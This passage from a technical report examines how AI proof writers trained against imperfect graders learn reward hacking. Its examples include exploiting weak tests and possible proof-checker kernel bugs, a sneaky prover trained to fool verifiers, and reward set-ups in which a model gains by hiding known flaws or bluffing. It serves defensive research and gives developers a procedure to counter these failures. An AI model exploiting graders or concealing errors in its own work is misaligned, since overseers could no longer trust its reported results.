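This is reassuring, but it is one person's reading of a sample from the finished system, compared with a grader that had not supplied the reward. It can't show whether the training grader's false acceptance rate changed during training. The evaluator also noticed circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications in the original model's proofs, and attributed them to earlier training that had rewarded final answers.

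*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* compares an automatic grader with human experts across 170 internal models that Google DeepMind built while preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' average grades was 0.87, so they ranked the models similarly, but the grader's grades could still be too high. If it gave every model two points more than the experts did, the correlation would be 1.

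*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing this, but with medical and scientific questions instead of proofs. The researchers trained models on scores from either a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements, or a stronger one, which agreed on 92%. At regular points during training, they compared the grader's scores with the panel's. The stronger grader reduced hacking but did not end it. Throughout training, the panel rejected some of the points that the grader had newly credited.

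### When an imperfect check still trains well

Training against an imperfect checker can still greatly improve a proof writer. In this report's first worked example, 10% of the submitted proofs were correct, as were 67% of the proofs the checker accepted. If training simply made the proof writer reproduce the mix of accepted proofs, its share of correct proofs would rise from 10% to 67%. Further rounds would not improve it, because the checker would then accept everything it wrote.

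The best evidence that natural errors in a checker can be fairly harmless comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the three or so tests that normally come with each task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. Many wrong programs passed the ordinary tests. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed real bugs in about 48%.

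After 400 steps, the copy trained on the weaker tests was only 0.2 percentage points behind on new tasks, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely according to the analysis. The weaker tests overstated its progress by about eight points. But the share of wrong programs that earned the reward did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes.

The kind of mistake probably explains much of the difference from the experiments with digits and trains. Copying the hint or listing the trains worked on every problem, so each success made the same behaviour more likely on the next one. But in the largest group of accepted errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a bug that passes three tests on one task is little help on another. The models were small and the training runs were short, and a stronger model might find a trick that works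 on more tasks.

Random errors in a checker also tend to do less harm than consistent ones. Zhang cites experiments in which random mistakes in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training, because such mistakes average out. A consistent mistake rewards the same wrong work every time. In other experiments Zhang cites, researchers added consistent false acceptances to arithmetic checks, with results ranging from slower progress to complete collapse. The pattern of the errors predicted the damage better than their overall rate did, so a published false acceptance rate is not enough to tell whether a checker is safe to train with.

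### Whether training could find a way through a kernel

Training has led systems to exploit weak tests, language-model judges and gaps in the software around Lean. None of the exploits in this section required a fault in a proof assistant's kernel, though people fear that training could teach a prover to exploit one. AI systems have found kernel bugs when people asked them to look.

GasStationManager warned in May 2025 that if a proof checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will eventually find it, and the reward will train the model to use it. Nobody would be alerted, since the false proofs would count as successes. Rute replied that the trusted part of the software can be small and heavily inspected, so that only something like a real kernel bug would let a false proof through. The DeepSeek case supports Rute's reply, since an ordinary list of axioms exposed every false proof in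 the audit.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs at least once. The gap that DeepSeek's model used could open during an ordinary failed proof, so a prover could easily come across it. But many of the known kernel bugs required deliberately constructed input. If each attempt had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering such a bug by accident, a training run with 100 million attempts would have about a 10% chance of triggering it at least once.

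A model that can search for software bugs could do much better than chance, and the bug searches of summer 2026 showed that such models exist. If one got a false proof past the kernel during training, the reward would make similar attempts more likely, and the rising pass rate would look like ordinary progress.

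## Designing checks that keep working under training

A proof writer trained against a fixed checker can learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore retrained its checker as its proof writer improved, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes. The proof writer produces prose proofs for competition problems, and its reward comes from the checker, a language model that grades proofs without a reference solution.

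### Grading the grader's objections

The grader lists a proof's faults and then scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs in the same way, and training rewarded the grader for matching their scores. The reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the grader's.

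This formula does not take the list of faults into account. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A grader that overlooks the division but invents a sign error elsewhere also gives it 0 and earns full marks. *AdvancedMathBench* found that ordinary graders, too, often reject wrong proofs for the wrong reasons.

To address this, Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier*, a model that reviews the grader's objections. Experts rated a set of the grader's reviews on whether the faults it reported were real and justified the score it gave, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The developers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the grader could receive no reward for a correct score if it had invented the faults. On proofs set aside from training, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to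 0.96, and the grader scored the proofs as accurately as before.

However, both quality figures are scores from the meta-verifier, and the grader was trained to raise those scores. Some of the gain could come from reviews that score higher without being better. New expert scores for the later reviews would show how much of the gain is real.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, the meta-verifier has an easier job because it only has to compare the grader's review with a full analysis that experts wrote for each training proof. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. But the method required about 2,000 expert annotations, and wrong proofs were over-represented because the researchers had picked difficult cases. To keep the grader from learning to reject too many proofs, they added about 1,200 repaired proofs that models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had judged correct. In the same study,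 each of these two models accepted more than a quarter of wrong proofs, so some of the added proofs may be wrong too.

### Paying the proof writer to admit flaws

DeepSeek's proof writer also reviews its own work. At first it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to 0.76 times the grader's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-review. The self-review scores highest when it matches the grader's score and the meta-verifier rates the review highly.

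Suppose the proof writer knows that its proof has a fatal flaw, and the meta-verifier approves of any self-review that agrees with the grader. The rewards are then:

| | Grader finds the flaw | Grader misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Proof writer admits the flaw | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Proof writer calls the proof correct | 0 | 1 |

If the grader misses the flaw with probability x, hiding it gets an average reward of x, and admitting it gets 0.76x + 0.24(1 − x). Hiding it therefore gets the higher reward when x is above 1/2, so the incentive to be honest works only for flaws that the grader usually finds. A low average error rate doesn't guarantee this, because the grader can still miss certain kinds of error almost every time.

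### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the proof writer improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the grader needs new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The grader reviews each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every review that reports a fault, several times over, and the review counts if most of these examinations confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed reviews agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, it gets 1. Experts label the remaining proofs, or the developers discard them.

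In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure. If every review misses an error in a proof, the proof is labelled 1 and enters the training data as correct, and the next grader learns to accept that error. Experts could estimate how often errors are missed by reading a random sample of the proofs labelled 1.

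### Who judged DeepSeek's results

Human experts judged the best-known results, but the system's own grader judged some of the others:

| Result | Judge |
|---|---|
| Solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts |
| Solved 4 of 6 problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition | Experts |
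| Beat most rival systems on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts |
| Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems | Its own grader |
| Improved its proofs of 31 shortlisted olympiad problems by revising them | Its own grader |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the weakest evidence here because DeepSeek had trained its proof writer to score well with this family of graders, and the other models had no such training.

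The competition results are good evidence that the grader still worked after training, at least on problems like those it had trained on. For each problem, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised the best ones until a proof passed 64 separate reviews or the system reached its limit of 16 rounds. The experts gave full marks on 20 of the 24 problems in the three competitions, and all 20 of those proofs had passed every review. On the other four, the proof writer usually identified the real gaps itself.

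### Prover-verifier games

Another way to strengthen a checker is to train a second proof writer to deceive it. This idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In one of the paper's tasks, a verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and a prover always argues that it does. The verifier learned to get coordinates from the prover and check that location. The prover can send the plus sign's location if there is one, but otherwise it sends the most convincing location it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

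The outcome of the game depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to what the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the prover does best by sending evidence that meets the verifier's standard. Anil and colleagues prove that this second version is in equilibrium exactly when true claims can always pass and false ones never can. The theorem assumes ideal players, but it supports fixing the standard of proof before the proof writer starts training.

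Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and school arithmetic. Each round has two stages:

1. A small verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier provers.
2. One larger model learns two roles by reinforcement learning. As the *helpful* prover, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns them for wrong solutions that do.

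The verifier and the provers train on different problems. After each round, the verifier has seen more of the tricks that fooled earlier versions.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them. These provers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack on verifiers from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks succeeded until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover so similar to it can easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for it.

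The method requires knowing which solutions are wrong. Answer keys exist for school arithmetic but not for proofs of open problems. A developer could instead ask the sneaky prover to prove statements already known to be false, since every such proof must contain an error. The verifier might then learn to recognise false statements instead of faulty steps, so its training would also need to include wrong proofs of true theorems.

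### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately than solutions from before the training. The helpful prover's solutions became easier for the contractors to judge over the rounds, but it answered fewer problems correctly than the model trained only for right answers. This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

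Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* trains only for right answers and then stays fixed. A *translator* learns to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check, while keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and the verifier trains on the output of both translators. On school arithmetic, the accuracies were:

| Model | Right answers |
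|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost bound to match the solver's. Kim and Lee ran no tests with human readers, so it is unknown whether people find the translations easier to check. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its low score.

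The division works less well for theorems than for problems with numerical answers, which are easy to compare before and after translation. With a theorem, the translator could keep the statement but replace the whole argument, as AI systems sometimes do when they turn prose into Lean. Someone would then have to check the new proof separately.

### Auditing accepted proofs

The training record can't show which accepted outputs are wrong, so that information has to come from outside the record. Moya and colleagues use the term *audit* for finding out whether an accepted output is correct.

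Training a model away from the errors an audit finds can also make correct proofs rarer if they share features with the errors, such as a confident style. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, this correction at first reduced both errors and correct outputs. They therefore remove any part of the correction that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises. If the correction leaves the total number of accepted outputs unchanged, any drop in accepted errors is matched by an equal rise in accepted correct outputs.

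They also derive a limit on the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the size of the correction, κ measures its effectiveness, and D is the most that training pushes towards errors. The effect of the initial share of errors fades, and the upper limit on the share approaches D/(4λκ), so doubling the correction halves this value. The result depends on the audits covering all accepted errors and the correction staying effective throughout.

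Auditing a random sample of accepted answers can work nearly as well as auditing all of them. In the experiment with digit sequences, 2.2% of answers were correct after training without audits, compared with 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. When audits are rare, each error found has to represent several (four, if a quarter of answers are audited), which makes the correction noisier.

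Auditing proofs would take far more work than auditing digits. If an expert needs a day and a half per proof, as in the second First Proof batch, auditing a quarter of 10,000 accepted proofs would take 3,750 working days. Translating the sampled proofs into Lean would take less work where it is feasible. A slower and more accurate grader could also do the audits, though the proof writer might then learn that grader's weaknesses. A grader used for every reward needs to be fast. Qu and colleagues chose the small model GPT-OSS-20B as the grader for QED-Nano partly because a slow grader would have held up the training.

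### Paying for certificates

Some claims come with evidence that a program can check, such as a counterexample showing that a lemma is false. But no amount of testing can confirm a claim that a lemma has no counterexample. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what a model learns when training rewards both kinds of claim.

In one task, the model has to decide whether a computer program is correct. It gets a reward of b for answering "correct", and the reward does not check that answer. It gets r for answering "buggy" and giving an input on which the program really fails, or nothing if the input doesn't work. Answering "correct" on a buggy program is a *bluff*, and it always gets b. If the model's counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt gets pr on average. The model should therefore stay honest during training if pr/b is above 1. For example, with p =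 0.7 and b = 1, r has to be at least 1.43.

This simple rule worked well in seven sets of experiments with small models, on logic puzzles, programs and school arithmetic. Most runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, and no run above it did. Yet the models that collapsed into bluffing still had the relevant information. For one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart after the collapse.

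Practice can restore honesty just below the threshold, because a model that keeps trying gets better at finding valid evidence. At pr/b = 0.95, with p measured before training, all four runs on these puzzles first shifted towards bluffing and then recovered. A control experiment rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, but the reward didn't increase as the model improved, and all four runs collapsed into bluffing.

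Raising r too far causes the opposite problem. At pr/b = 2, two programming models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs. At pr/b = 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because they had learned to report bugs too readily. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model has improved. On harder logic puzzles, a model trained this way gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant puzzles throughout. The same model trained on the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, then partly recovered.

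When both verdicts can have certificates, it is better to reward only certificates. When Bottman and Oblomkov did this with the logic puzzles, the models stayed at least 90% honest. The same approach is possible for mathematics in Lean, where a proof certifies that a statement is true and a proof of its negation certifies that it is false. A prose grader can support an objection with a counterexample, but it has no certificate for "I found no error", so rewarding that verdict too highly could teach it to stop looking for errors.

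### Keeping a check out of training

A check that supplies no reward gives better evidence of progress because training has not favoured its particular mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows what such a check can reveal. Its panel of three stronger models played no part in the reward. The table gives the share of newly awarded points (those the training grader had added since the last evaluation) that all three panel members rejected:

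| Training grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's scores kept rising until about the end of training, so anyone watching only those scores would have had no reason to stop early. But on a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with this grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

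A stronger grader does not solve the problem if it applies the same flawed criteria. The weak and strong graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as awarding a point when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. Even when the strong grader was used for training, judges with the marking scheme preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. For proofs, a held-out check should therefore use a different method from the training grader, such as formalising a sample of the proofs or deriving the results again.

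A held-out check loses its value when developers use it to choose among versions. Suppose 20 versions of a proof writer each solve half of all problems, and each is tested on a different random set of 100. Luck alone will lift the best score to about 59%. Using more problems would reduce this effect, but selection also favours versions whose errors the check happens to miss, and a larger test doesn't fix that. Developers who choose a version this way need another, unused check to measure how good it is.

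### Measuring error rates with planted errors

One can estimate how often a checker accepts wrong proofs by giving it proofs with known errors, as Trojan-Bench does. If it accepts 12 out of 300, its false acceptance rate on such errors is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%. If it accepts none of the 300, the rate could still be as high as 1%. A few dozen planted errors are therefore too few to show that a checker is nearly perfect.

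Each planted error must break the proof. Changing a constant from 5 to 6, for example, may leave a bound that is weaker but still valid. The checker should also receive correct proofs in the same style, since it could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything. Because the location of each planted error is known, a rejection should count as a success only if the checker's explanation identifies that error.

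The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' deceptive prover had low success rates, but one that adapts to the verifier could succeed more often. A sneaky prover trained against the checker gives a harder test. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover learned to write mostly sound solutions with increasingly subtle flaws. Errors that experts find in the proof writer's recent accepted proofs are also useful, because they show what training is currently teaching it.

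### A procedure for developers

1. Before training starts, fix the theorem statements and the standard of proof. Use formal proofs and a kernel wherever possible.
2. Set up separate checks for the reward, for choosing among versions and for the final evaluation, each with its own problems.
3. Measure the training grader's false acceptance rate for each kind of planted error. If it almost always misses one kind, fix that before using it as a reward.
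4. Pay for certificates where they exist. Where a model can also earn a reward for an unsupported claim, make sure that an honest attempt pays more on average, and check that the model still recognises correct work.
5. During training, audit a random sample of accepted proofs and repeat the planted-error test with errors based on the latest proofs.
6. Save versions often and investigate any sudden rise in the pass rate. The developers of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* noticed one around step 80, traced it to loopholes in their check, repaired the reward and resumed training from that step. The repaired run produced a higher share of valid proofs than the one that had continued with the loopholes.
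7. Run the final check once, on the chosen version, and publish who or what judged each result.
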